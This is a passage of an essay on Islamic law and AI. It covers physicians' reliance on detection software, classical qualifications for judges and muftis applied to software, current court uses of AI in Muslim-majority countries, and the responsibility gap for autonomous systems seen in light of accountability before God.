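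Individual claims would be a poor remedy. A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means that in 1,000 examinations, about 60 fewer patients would learn that they had an adenoma. No patient could prove that he was one of them, since doctors also miss growths without AI. The hospital can see the pattern, so it has the stronger duty to look for it. It could schedule regular sessions without the software and tell each doctor how his rate is changing. A doctor who learned that his rate had fallen and did nothing would be like the owner of the leaning wall who ignored a warning.

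A doctor need not be able to do everything without help. Needing a thermometer to measure a fever does not make him incompetent. But detection software is wrong more often than a thermometer, so he needs enough skill to notice its errors. If the software is down and he knows he depends on it, he should tell the patient, who agreed to be examined by someone competent and may prefer to wait.

### Refusing the better tool

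A doctor who keeps the software switched off and misses a cancer it would have marked is negligent if the tool is proven and in ordinary use, because accepted procedure depends on what the profession does. A surgeon who refused to sterilise his instruments would be liable today, although surgeons two centuries ago were not.

Detection software does not seem to have reached that point. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that the true gain is smaller, because the doctors may have done worse than usual without the software. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, says nobody yet knows whether finding more small growths reduces deaths from cancer. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures.

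An experienced doctor could therefore reasonably leave the software off, particularly after the Norwegian trial. The case for using it is stronger for the less experienced doctors, who found more polyps with it. A hospital that has the software but withholds it from them should have a good reason.

A court would compare a doctor who refuses to use AI software with his colleagues. Before God, his reasons would matter too. If he had read the evidence and doubted it, he would have little to fear. He would be in a worse position if he thought the software would help his patients but didn't use it because he disliked being corrected.

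## May a machine judge a case or issue a fatwa?

A defendant in an Islamic court does not choose his judge, the *qadi*, who can have him brought in by force and take away his house. A mufti has no such power, since the person who asks him for a fatwa may ignore it. Jurists wrote detailed lists of the qualifications for each role, and these lists are the best place to start when asking whether software could fill either.

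### Al-Mawardi's seven conditions

*On Qadis*, a translated excerpt from al-Mawardi's treatise on government, lists seven conditions for a judge and gives a reason for most of them.

| Condition | Al-Mawardi's reason | What it mainly secures |
|---|---|---|
| Adult man | A child is not accountable, so his words cannot bind others; women, he says, are unsuited to authority | Someone who answers; authority |
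| Intelligence | The judge must resolve obscure cases | Accuracy |
| Freedom | A slave has no authority over himself | Authority |
| Islam | An unbeliever may not rule over believers or testify | Authority |
| Rectitude | People must be able to trust him whether he is pleased or angry | Accuracy and someone who answers |
| Sight and hearing | He must tell claims from denials | Accuracy |
| Knowledge of the law | He must settle lawsuits correctly | Accuracy |

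A machine might meet the conditions meant to ensure accuracy, and on some points it might do better than a human judge. The Majalla's book on judges, *Administration of Justice by the Court*, forbids a judge to rule when trouble, hunger or lack of sleep stops him thinking clearly (1812), and software does not get hungry or tired. Al-Mawardi's fuller text, *Ahkam as-Sultaniyya*, also requires whoever appoints a judge to know his qualities already or examine him, as the Prophet questioned his companion Mu'adh before sending him to Yemen. A ministry could examine a program more extensively, on ten thousand decided cases.

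The condition about knowledge requires a judge to be capable of *ijtihad*, independent reasoning from the Qur'an, the hadith, the rulings of the first generations and analogy. Abu Hanifa accepted a judge who lacked this ability, provided he consulted others. Al-Mawardi reports that most jurists disagreed, because a man who merely follows other people's opinions may live by them himself but is not fit to make decisions that bind litigants. A program that predicts what past judges would have said is presumably such a follower. Abu Hanifa's view is more favorable to the program, though he was describing a man who consults others and then decides.

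The judge also has to reason afresh when the same question comes back, even if he ends up contradicting himself. 'Umar gave opposite rulings on a shared inheritance in different years. When someone pointed this out, he answered that each ruling followed what he had decided at the time. Al-Mawardi did not regard consistency, which is often presented as an advantage of software, as a judge's duty.

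Al-Mawardi held that a ruler may not order a judge to follow one school in all his judgments. Later states narrowed the judge's freedom. Under article 1801 of the Majalla, the sovereign may order the courts to follow a particular jurist's opinion on a particular matter, and a judgment that departs from it cannot be enforced. When a state fixes more of the law in advance, judges need less independent reasoning, and it is easier to check whether a program has applied the law correctly.

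The jurists also disagreed about whether a judge must be a man. Abu Hanifa allowed a woman to judge in any matter on which she could testify. Al-Tabari allowed it in every case, a view that al-Mawardi dismisses as contrary to consensus and to the Qur'an. Malaysia appointed its first women sharia judges in 2010, so a condition that al-Mawardi considered settled proved open to revision. That probably gives only a little hope to people who want to revise the other conditions for machines, because a woman was always a mukallaf and the dispute was about whether she could hold authority over men. Al-Mawardi reports no disagreement about whether a judge must be sane and adult.

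Accountability is not enough either. A slave is a mukallaf and will answer to God for what he does, yet he cannot be a judge. Al-Mawardi allows him to give fatwas and relate hadiths because neither involves exercising authority over anyone. A judge therefore has to know the law, be answerable for his rulings, and hold public authority conferred by the ruler. A program could at most meet the first requirement. Legislation could perhaps give its output authority, but could not make the program answerable to God.

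### Right by accident

*The Office of the Judge (Kitab Al-Aqdiyah)*, a book of Abu Dawud's collection, includes a hadith that it describes as the soundest on its subject. In this hadith, the Prophet describes three kinds of judges. Those who know what is right and judge by it go to Paradise. Those who know what is right but judge unjustly go to Hell, as do those who judge people in ignorance.

The third judge may be well-meaning. In Ibn Majah's version, the transmitter Abu Hashim comments that, without this hadith, "we would have said" that a judge who does his best goes to Paradise. Al-Bukhari and Muslim both include a more generous report, in which a judge who exerts himself earns two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong. Scholars usually reconcile the two by applying the second only to a judge qualified to exert himself, because an ignorant man is guilty of sitting in judgment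 at all.

The hadith makes no exception for the ignorant judge who happens to be right. Al-Mawardi draws the legal consequence that an unfit appointee's rulings are rejected even when they are sound and just, and adds that the sin falls on both the appointee and whoever appointed him.

Suppose two brothers dispute a field, and an ignorant judge awards it to the one who looks more honest. He will be right about half the time, but even then he has gambled with the owner's field. Suppose instead that a program decides such disputes and agrees with a panel of qualified judges in 98 cases out of 100. Its defender can argue that the hadith condemns gambling with people's rights, and that relying on a well-tested program is much less of a gamble than relying on most human judges.

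A defender of machine judges can give a fair account of why judging in ignorance is wrong, but the texts require more than his account does. In the hadith, the judge who is saved knows what is right, and most jurists deny that software knows anything. Al-Mawardi rejects an unqualified man's rulings regardless of how often they are right. The defender would have to argue that this rule was a precaution for a time when nobody could measure a judge's error rate. That is possible, though al-Mawardi does not give this reason.

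Regardless of that argument, the hadith applies most directly to human beings. A judge who signs a program's draft without understanding the law behind it is judging in ignorance, even if the draft is excellent. An official who gives such a program its own court is like someone who appoints an unfit judge. Al-Mawardi blames both the judge and the person who appointed him, but a program cannot sin, so only the official is to blame.

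### What a judge could hand to others

Judges relied on staff and deputies. Tillier (2022), in *Dispute Settlement in the Medieval Islamic East*, describes a judge who usually sat in the city's main mosque with secretaries, a chamberlain, guards and official witnesses. He could summon a defendant or have him brought in by force. He could also delegate the whole job, and Tillier notes that the judge of a small town was usually the deputy of the judge of a larger one.

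Judges in the early Abbasid period had few assistants and often checked witnesses' character themselves. Tillier tells of Sawwar ibn 'Abdallah, a judge of Basra in the 750s and after, who rode to a witness's quarter at night with an assistant and knocked on doors to ask the neighbours what sort of man the witness was. Later judges had staff for this, so the inquiry could be delegated, at least in part, although the verdict often depended on it.

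Under the Majalla, the court provides a competent and reliable interpreter for anyone who does not know the language (1825). A judge may ask another person's opinion on a point of law (1811), but may appoint a deputy only if he is authorised to do so (1805). Article 1806, the most relevant to AI, allows a judge to rule on evidence that his deputy heard, provided the deputy also has the power to give judgment. If the person who heard the evidence had authority only to investigate, the judge may not rule on that person's report and must hear the evidence again himself.

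Suppose a program listens to three hours of testimony in a divorce case and gives the judge a one-page summary. The program has no power to give judgment, so under article 1806 the judge cannot rely on the summary alone. He can use it to find his place in testimony he has heard. This restriction is narrower than a ban on AI in court, and it fits the advice that al-Mawardi reports the Prophet giving 'Ali, never to rule for one party before hearing the other.

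Some features of a deputy's job would suit a program. Al-Mawardi allows a ruler to limit a judge to certain subjects, days or sums of money, and he mentions a judge in one of Basra's mosques who heard only claims of up to 200 dirhams or 20 dinars. A small-claims court like this would be a natural place to try software, since little money is at stake. But al-Mawardi does not set lighter conditions for the judge of small claims, who was a judge like any other within his jurisdiction.

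Al-Mawardi also requires that everyone know who the judge is. A ruler cannot say that whoever sits as judge on Saturday is his representative, even if he specifies someone capable of ijtihad, because the appointee is unknown. He can, however, name several people and let one of them sit. A ministry that assigned small claims to whichever version of a program its supplier was running that week would not meet this requirement, but it could do so by naming and examining one version.

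Even the rules on bias cause some trouble for a machine. A judge may not rule in favour of his parents, his children, his business partner or someone who lives at his expense (1808). Software has no relatives, but it has an owner. If the woman who was refused housing support sues the ministry, and the ministry also supplied the court's software, she has good reason to object.

### What courts now let AI do

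Some of the best-documented uses of AI by courts in Muslim-majority countries are in courts that are not sharia courts. Malaysia keeps its sharia courts, which deal mainly with the family and religious matters of Muslims, separate from its civil courts. Dubai's international financial centre has its own English-language common-law courts, and Qatar's financial centre has a similar commercial court. In Saudi Arabia, Islamic law governs the ordinary courts, though the kingdom has recently codified large parts of it.

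The Malaysian example is the closest to judging. In February 2020, civil courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a program that suggests sentences based on earlier cases, starting with offences such as drug possession. The magistrate sees the suggestion and decides. Defence lawyers objected that criminal procedure did not provide for such a tool. In classical terms, the magistrate is asking for an opinion, which article 1811 allows on a point of law. The danger is that a busy magistrate will stop disagreeing with the program, and so hand over the decision without appointing anyone to make it.

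Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Justice opened what it called a virtual enforcement court in 2022. The ministry says the system handles requests to enforce existing judgments and debts without human intervention, and cuts the procedure from twelve steps to two. This goes further than Malaysia in removing people, but the task is closer to that of the court's guards than to the judge's, because someone has already established the debt. If the debtor says he paid it last month, a judge has to hear the new dispute.

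The rules in the two financial centres are mostly about lawyers. The Dubai courts issued guidance in December 2023 telling parties to declare early if they intend to rely on AI-generated material. In 2025 the Qatari court dealt with a lawyer who had cited cases that did not exist. Neither court was applying sharia procedure, but an Islamic court has the same interest in genuine citations.

Planned systems tend to go further than those in use. In 2024 the justice ministry of the United Arab Emirates announced a "virtual advocate" to help with pleadings in simple cases, and planned to test it later. Even this system would only represent a party, and a judge would still make the ruling. None of these systems decides a disputed claim by itself, so none yet tests al-Mawardi's conditions directly. Translation, legal research and record-keeping raise few difficulties, because judges have always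 delegated this work and remained responsible for how they used it.

### Stating a rule and applying it to someone

A mufti's answer is closer to a report than to a verdict. According to Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, a 2026 article on recent juristic responses to AI, al-Qarafi compared the mufti to a translator who conveys his patron's meaning to people who do not understand him. The patron is God, and the listener may accept or reject the translation. The Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi applied the difference between a fatwa and a verdict to the case of a Muslim who steals from a foreigner abroad, where the foreigner then brings proof to a Muslim court. Tillier explains that, on the Hanafi view, the judge has no jurisdiction over what happened abroad, so he cannot order the thief to pay. He can, however, give him a fatwa telling him to return the property.

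If a fatwa is a kind of report, it is less obvious why a machine should not give one. People have long learned rulings from books, and a book is not a mukallaf. AbuTaleb and colleagues distinguish *naql*, transmitting a settled ruling, which even a child can do by reading aloud, from *ifta'*, issuing a fatwa. They would let AI retrieve and pass on basic settled knowledge, but not issue fatwas on its own, produce new legal reasoning, or apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances.

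A report in Abu Dawud's collection shows why the last prohibition matters. A man on a journey had a head wound and then needed a ritual bath. He asked his companions whether he could wipe himself with clean earth instead, as the law permits when there is no water. They told him he could not, since water was available. He washed and died. When the Prophet heard, he said that the companions had killed the man, and that they should have asked if they did not know. The companions had stated a real rule more or less correctly, but they were wrong to think that it settled the case of a wounded man.

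A chatbot could easily make the same mistake. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite tests from early 2024 in which legal AI tools gave false information in 17 to 34 percent of answers. They accept that newer systems rarely invent citations, but say the systems still misread the context of a case and cite precedents that do not apply. Such errors are harder to spot than a citation to a book that does not exist.

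The line between stating a rule and applying it is not always clear. Suppose a man writes that he forgot he was fasting and drank water. Most schools hold that his fast is valid, while the Malikis tell him to make up the day. If the program tells him that his fast is valid, it has applied a rule to his circumstances, which AbuTaleb and colleagues would seem to forbid. If it says only that "whoever drinks forgetfully" keeps his fast, it has transmitted a rule, but the man will immediately draw the same conclusion.

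The Yaqeen paper borrows al-Shatibi's term for fitting a rule to a case. He thought that ordinary believers do some of this themselves. A layman who knows that a few stray movements do not spoil a prayer, but that many do, has to decide whether his were few or many. So perhaps the program can state the rule and its conditions and let the layman compare them with his own case when the comparison is easy. The head wound was not an easy case, and the danger is that the man would not have realized this and the program would not have detected it.

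### Why a robot may not be a mufti

Most scholars who have written on the question reach the same conclusion as the Yaqeen paper. Zulkepli and colleagues, who were willing to let software trade shares unsupervised, reserved religious rulings for humans. A lecturer quoted in Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* permits AI only as an auxiliary tool, for tasks such as organising references and comparing texts. Fazal summarises the view that Shauqi 'Allam, the former Grand Mufti of Egypt, gave in his paper for the Doha session that produced Resolution 258. 'Allam permits using AI to research a fatwa because it saves time. He does not permit programming a robot to issue fatwas, because the robot cannot understand the particular case, place it in the right category of law, tell whether a ruling applies generally, or allow for differences of time,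 place and custom.

These claims about ability, like the general argument that machines do not understand, could weaken as software improves. A program can ask the user where he lives and what people there usually mean by a phrase. AbuTaleb and colleagues already list adjusting answers to a questioner's school of law and location among the benefits of generative AI.

AbuTaleb and colleagues' second argument depends less on ability. A scholar forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind his ruling and be held to it, and is liable for it before God and the community. They call this "accountable authorship" and say that ijtihad presupposes it, whatever thinking turns out to consist of. An answer that a model produces by itself has no such author. Even if the model prints a chain of reasoning, nobody has committed himself to it.

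This argument supports a narrower rule than a ban on machine-written fatwas, because a mufti can serve as the author that a machine-written fatwa lacks. If he reads the draft, checks the sources and signs it, the fatwa is his, just as it would be if a student had drafted it. If he signs without reading it, he has the same problem as the judge who signs in ignorance.

In August 2025, Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, held a conference on training muftis in the age of AI. Fazal reports that Nazeer Ayyad, the Grand Mufti, asked whether fiqh is "merely a set of deductive mechanisms that can be programmed". Ayyad also wanted fatwa councils rather than technology companies to control the systems that generate fatwas. An institution would then be responsible for the answers, but each fatwa would still lack an author. Ahmad al-Nur al-Hallu, the mufti of Chad, counted the loss of religious responsibility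 among the dangers of AI, but also called it essential that muftis learn to use the tools.

Fazal thinks contemporary jurists have made things harder for themselves by often treating the fatwa as a way of producing answers, whereas the older tradition treated it as a continuing dialogue between revelation and people's lives. He has a point, because if a fatwa is valuable only for its correct answer, a machine that is correct more often than the local mufti is a serious rival.

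Jurists have changed their minds about devices before. One South Asian Hanafi mufti first ruled that using a loudspeaker in prayer invalidated the prayer, and later allowed it while advising against it. But the loudspeaker only amplified a human voice, and a person still had to lead the prayer, so it is a better precedent for a program that passes on a scholar's fatwa than for one that writes its own.

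### Shi'i scholars and a larger role

Some Twelver Shi'i scholars expect AI to contribute more to legal reasoning itself. *Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Shi’i Ijtihad* (2024) explains why the work seems suited to AI. Shi'i jurists reject personal opinion as a source of law. To answer a question, a jurist looks for relevant Qur'anic verses, consults the commentaries, checks grammar and vocabulary, examines the hadiths and the reliability of each transmitter, and reviews the opinions of jurists over some twelve centuries. Few people master the more than twelve disciplines this requires, and a single fatwa can take hours or days.

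Seminary scholars have for years used narrower programs that find hadiths with the same content in different words, or work out which of several transmitters with the same name a chain refers to. Ayatollah Muballighi thinks AI could make possible discussions and results that were previously almost out of reach. Scholars could trace transmitters more thoroughly, study the historical setting of earlier fatwas as well as of the texts, and find inconsistencies within the law. The article infers that some rulings might change as a result. For example, a jurist would have good reason to reconsider a ruling if he discovered that his predecessors had misidentified a transmitter it rests on.

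Other Shi'i scholars who support the use of AI also fear that students will lose touch with the sources and become worse at deduction, and that jurists will forget that the purpose of the work is nearness to God. The first two fears resemble the worry that doctors who rely on software will miss growths without it, but nobody has yet measured such a loss in jurists. *Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Shi’i Ijtihad* concludes that generative models are not yet suitable, though it allows that rapid progress may change this.

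Even the optimists leave the ruling with a jurist. Hamid Derayati's argument about intention and will comes from the same scholarly community. The rules on following a jurist also support this role for a jurist. Most Twelver jurists hold that a layperson must choose a living scholar to follow. However accurately a program reproduced a dead ayatollah's opinions, following it would not meet this requirement, just as following his books does not.

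### Places without a scholar

The strongest case for letting AI answer religious questions concerns people who have nobody else to ask. AbuTaleb and colleagues estimate that there are 1.9 billion Muslims and too few qualified scholars, especially where Muslims are a minority. They concede that many of these people would get no answer without AI. Dubai already runs a virtual fatwa service that people can consult at any hour.

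AbuTaleb and colleagues nevertheless rank access below the integrity of religious guidance. They class access as an improvement rather than a necessity, because waiting for a fatwa rarely threatens a community's faith. This reasoning applies less well to the person they had just described, who could wait indefinitely without reaching a scholar. They also want every system to advise users to consult a qualified scholar, but that would not help him either.

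Fazal traces how classical jurists, facing a similar shortage, relaxed their rules. Until about 1100, they generally required a mufti to be capable of ijtihad. Al-Amidi accepted someone who could reason within an existing school's method. Ibn al-Salah, in the thirteenth century, allowed a man who only followed others' opinions to give fatwas where nobody better was available. Ibn Daqiq al-'Id argued that strict requirements would cause great hardship, and that an upright man who knew his school's teaching was enough.

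The jurists thus greatly lowered the standard of learning but still required an upright man, which suggests that accuracy was the more negotiable requirement. A supporter of AI can cite the lower standard of learning, since a good program can now draw on more legal knowledge than many village preachers had. The requirement of uprightness weakens the case for AI, unless an upright person or council takes responsibility for the program.

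Some jurists hold the questioner partly responsible. Al-Nawawi quotes the theologian Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini on a man who destroys property because of a fatwa that turns out to be plainly wrong. A qualified mufti must pay for the loss, but an unqualified one owes nothing, because the questioner was at fault for asking him. Al-Nawawi doubted this rule. Applied strictly, it would be hard on a man who relied on a chatbot to divide his father's estate and gave his sister too little. He would owe her the difference in any case, and whether he was excused would depend on whether he could have asked someone better.

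Someone who can reach a chatbot can often reach a mufti too. A village with no scholar and no internet connection can use neither, and *Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Shi’i Ijtihad* warns that such places may be left further behind. A village with a connection can send its question to a fatwa office in another country. The muftis there have limited time, and AI could save a good deal of it by sorting the questions, answering the settled ones from approved texts, and drafting replies for a mufti to correct. The man with the head wound could not have waited for a mufti's reply. A program could best help someone in his position by telling him that the law makes allowances for injury and that he should keep the water off his wound.

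## Does accountability before God close the responsibility gap?

The driverless taxi killed the street vendor in low sun on a wet road, although its maker and its operator had both taken care. Philosophers call a harm like this a responsibility gap, because an autonomous system causes it and it seems unfair to blame any human. A Muslim might expect the doctrine of accountability to deal with the problem, since God knows everything people do and nobody escapes His judgment. Whether it does depends on whether someone is guilty but cannot be found, or nobody is guilty at all.

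### Machines that learn after they leave the factory

Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do about them. With ordinary machines, the manual determines who had control. If a man uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

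Matthias's main example is a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician on Earth steers it with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible, and that society bears the cost as it does for other accidents without fault. In the second version, the vehicle learns from its own video images which ground is easy to cross, then steers itself into the hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound. Matthias makes the same argument about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. A lift that learns by trial and error must make some errors, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this one.

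Matthias concludes that people must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms that are nobody's fault. In a footnote that makes the gap look smaller, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the sale and not for this particular wait, but a warning about the risk is often what the injured person was owed.

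Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He does not hold the programmers responsible, because they no longer control a system that learns, much as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do. The officer who launched it could be held responsible for accepting the risk, as with artillery, but Sparrow thinks this reasoning fails once the machine really chooses its own targets. He finds it hard to take seriously the idea of blaming the machine. He argues that the least we owe an enemy is that somebody can be held responsible for his death, so using such a weapon would be unethical. He accepts that some accidental deaths in war are nobody's responsibility, but objects to weapons whose killings would typically be like that.

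Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks compensation is the easier problem, since strict liability or social insurance can provide it. But injured people also want to see a culprit punished, and he argues that as robots cause more harm, people will find that neither the robots nor their manufacturers deserve punishment. He worries that they will pick scapegoats or lose trust in the law. He concedes that a strict retributivist would see no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and challenges the intuitions that make people want retribution in such cases.

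Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several problems have become mixed up:

- In a culpability gap, something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
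- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because private contractors built the system it relies on.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design and use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

They add that culpability gaps existed before learning machines. A large bureaucracy can produce such a gap when many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

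### Philosophers who see no gap, or do not mind it

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides replies to responsibility gaps into those that doubt the gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that find them worrying.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, belongs to the first group and regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adjust to new technology. Johannes Himmelreich argues that Sparrow is wrong about the officer. A commander who can decide whether to launch a weapon controls whether it does harm, and being in command can be enough to make her responsible. Another argument is that harms by AI tend to have too many responsible people, since everyone who built, sold, approved and used the system contributed.

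Peter Königs argues that those who worry about a responsibility gap have not made clear when exactly one arises or shown why it would be bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. A bridge may fall although its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is culpable. They would accept the same for AI if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what reasonable care means for a bridge but are still arguing about what it means for AI. They also fear that engineers would set the threshold themselves and then honestly conclude that they had met it.

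Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that such gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices, such as which patient gets the last bed, wrong someone no matter what one decides, and a machine could relieve people of making them.

More recently, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate largely repeats an older dispute about how much our idea of responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.

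### What an all-knowing judge can find

Human investigations into AI failures often cannot establish who was responsible, because logs are missing, minutes are vague and each employee remembers someone else approving the release. God's knowledge does not depend on such evidence. In Qur'an 99:7–8, whoever has done an atom's weight of good or evil will see it, and in 18:49 the guilty find a record that leaves out nothing small or great. God can therefore identify a guilty person, if there is one, despite the problem of many hands.

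God's judgment also addresses a difficulty that Danaher calls attenuation. If two hundred engineers each contributed slightly to a death, he argues, each deserves only slight blame, and the total may not match the harm. But in Islamic ethics, contributors to a wrong do not divide its guilt, so an engineer who skipped a test out of laziness is fully guilty of skipping it, however many colleagues did the same.

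God's judgment also does not depend on what the profession considers careful. Suppose every firm in an industry tests its software only on salaried customers, knowing that others will use it. A court may find that each firm met the ordinary standard. Before God, the custom is a weak defence for someone who knew better. Al-Ghazali's example of a merchant who sins by not learning to recognise bad coins suggests that it may not help someone who should have known, either.

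On this account, people are guilty more often than a court would find them. Much of the responsibility lies in the decision to launch, as those who deny the gap, particularly Himmelreich, also argue.

### Whether people blame less when a machine fails

Human judges may be easier to satisfy than God. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can escape blame by delegating to a machine. In the first half of 2019, they recruited 149 people, with an average age of 23, at a German university. Each had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count. For one group the substitute was another participant, and for the other it was an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the participants did. One of the ten answers, picked at random, decided whether a third person received extra money.

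The people on the receiving end then set a reward or penalty of up to 40 units, worth 4 euros, for each possible combination of choice and outcome. These were the average rewards after a failure:

| Group | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute was a human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Substitute was a machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto a machine but not onto another person. After a success, delegating made no significant difference, whether to a machine or a person.

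The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The significant result compares people who delegated with people who did not, within the machine group, and the paper reports no direct test between the machine and human groups after a failure. Delegating to a machine earned 4.7 units more than delegating to a human, but individual rewards varied so widely that this difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, which would not normally count as significant. The significant result was also one of four such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would fall below 0.05 by chance. The average reward was positive even after failures, so participants were choosing how generous to be rather than blaming anyone.

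Whatever advantage the machine may have offered, participants did not delegate to it significantly more often than to a human. Of the 73 who could use the machine, 41 did, against 35 of the 76 who could use a human. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Köbis and colleagues later found much more misuse of machines in their die-roll experiments, but their participants earned money by cheating, while those in Germany gained nothing by delegating.

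Other studies have tested whether people blame the machine itself. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite research in which people blamed AI systems that decided on bail about as much as human judges, with similar results in medicine and for self-driving cars. They suspect that people might blame software even more if it explains its decisions afterwards, because it seems to have acted for reasons, and that its developers could take advantage of this. People could blame a machine heavily without blaming the person who used it any less, so these results neither confirm nor refute the German experiment.

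A believer ultimately answers to God, not to other people. If observers blame someone less for delegating a decision to a machine, that may affect his reputation, but it doesn't change his guilt before God.

### When nobody was at fault

God's knowledge cannot identify a guilty person if no one is guilty. In Qur'an 2:286, God asks of a soul only what it can bear, and the verse ends with a prayer that He not take people to task if they forget or make a mistake. In a hadith in Muslim's collection, God answers that He has granted this prayer. According to another hadith, in Ibn Majah's collection, God overlooks mistakes, forgetfulness and what people do under compulsion. Critics have questioned its chain of transmission, but jurists widely accept the principle.

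Jurists distinguish two kinds of mistake in killing. A hunter may shoot at what he takes for a deer and find that it was a man, or he may shoot at a real deer, miss, and hit a man behind it. In both cases the hunter himself made the error, either in what he saw or in how he shot. In the taxi case the software misread the road, and the humans' only mistake was to trust a car that had passed every reasonable test, so they are, if anything, easier to excuse than the hunter.

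So if nobody intended the vendor's death, foresaw it, or neglected something that would have prevented it, nobody is guilty under the doctrine of accountability. The culpability gap remains for the same reason as in Matthias's account, because blame in both requires knowledge and some control. Anyone who argues that God always finds somebody to blame would have to give up the rule that He does not punish the innocent.

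It is harder to say whether this is a problem. Danaher sets out the strict retributivist's reasoning that no wrong has gone unpunished, so nothing is missing. The Qur'an similarly opposes the grieving family's wish for a culprit. In 17:33, God gives the heir of someone wrongfully killed a right to justice but forbids him to go too far. Commentators explain that Arabs before Islam might kill a more important member of the killer's tribe instead of the killer, a practice whose modern equivalent is the scapegoating Danaher describes.

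The rule also restricts one of the remedies Danaher considers. Under command responsibility, the head of a firm would answer for its robots as a general answers for his troops. Danaher cites as a warning the Japanese general Yamashita, who was tried and executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines although he was allegedly unaware of them. 6:164 would give an Islamic court good reason to refuse such a punishment unless the commander had himself done wrong, for example by failing to supervise his troops.

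### Khalid and the Banu Jadhima

An early Muslim case resembles Sparrow's. The Prophet sent Khalid ibn al-Walid to call the tribe of Banu Jadhima to Islam. According to al-Bukhari's report, they tried to say they had accepted it but used a word that meant they had changed religion. Khalid had many of them killed or captured. When the Prophet heard, he raised his hands and twice declared before God that he was innocent of what Khalid had done. The biographer Ibn Ishaq adds that the Prophet then sent 'Ali to pay for the dead and the lost property, even a dog's bowl.

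The Prophet had sent Khalid out, yet refused the guilt and paid the compensation. An officer is in roughly the same position if he takes proper care in sending out an autonomous weapon and it then bombs men who are surrendering. If he pays, he satisfies the Islamic rules on liability. But unlike Khalid, who still had to answer to God for what he had done, the weapon will never answer for anything. Sparrow's complaint would therefore stand, because the family of the dead would have payment and an apology but nobody they could accuse of killing their son.

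### Expiation under 4:92

Islamic law has an obligation between guilt and payment, the expiation in Qur'an 4:92, which requires an accidental killer to free a slave or fast for two months. The killer owes it even if the victim's family forgoes the blood money as charity, and owes only the expiation if the victim was a believer from a hostile people.

The verse ends by calling the fast a *tawba* from God, which usually means repentance. Al-Qurtubi explains that the killer needs to repent because he should have been more careful, but he also records a reading in which the word means a concession, with God accepting fasting from someone who has no slave to free. Al-Marghinani takes the first view. He says the killer does not bear the sin of killing but is not wholly free of sin, because he fell short of the greatest possible care, and he treats the duty to expiate as evidence of this.

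Several rules are hard to reconcile with his explanation. Most schools take an expiation out of the property of a child or insane person who kills, although the pen is lifted from both. The Hanafis exempt them, but require expiation from a sleeper who rolls onto someone and kills him, although the pen is lifted from sleepers too. Most schools also require no expiation for deliberate murder, because they think the crime is too serious for a fast to expiate. Al-Shafi'i disagreed, reasoning that a murderer needs it more. On the majority view, the innocent child owes an expiation and the murderer does not, which would be strange if expiation measured guilt.

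Al-Zamakhshari, a commentator who died in 1144, reasons that the killer has taken a believer out of the company of the living and so must bring another into the company of the free, since freeing someone from slavery is like giving him life. On this account, a person may have to do something because of what happened through him, even if he did nothing wrong.

When several people accidentally kill someone together, they share one payment of blood money, but most jurists require a full expiation from each of them.

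Even so, expiation fills little of the gap left by AI. It applies only to deaths, so it does nothing for the woman whose housing claim the software refused. The Shafi'is also require it of people who cause a death indirectly, but their standard case is a man who dug a well where he had no right to. A careful engineer whose car killed someone years later would probably not owe expiation.

### The lorry driver

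The closest secular idea is agent-regret, from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that no bystander feels, however sorry the bystander is. Friends will tell him that it was not his fault, and they will be right, but we would think badly of a driver who agreed too quickly and drove on untroubled. Williams adds that the driver may want to make amends, perhaps through an act that could only be symbolic.

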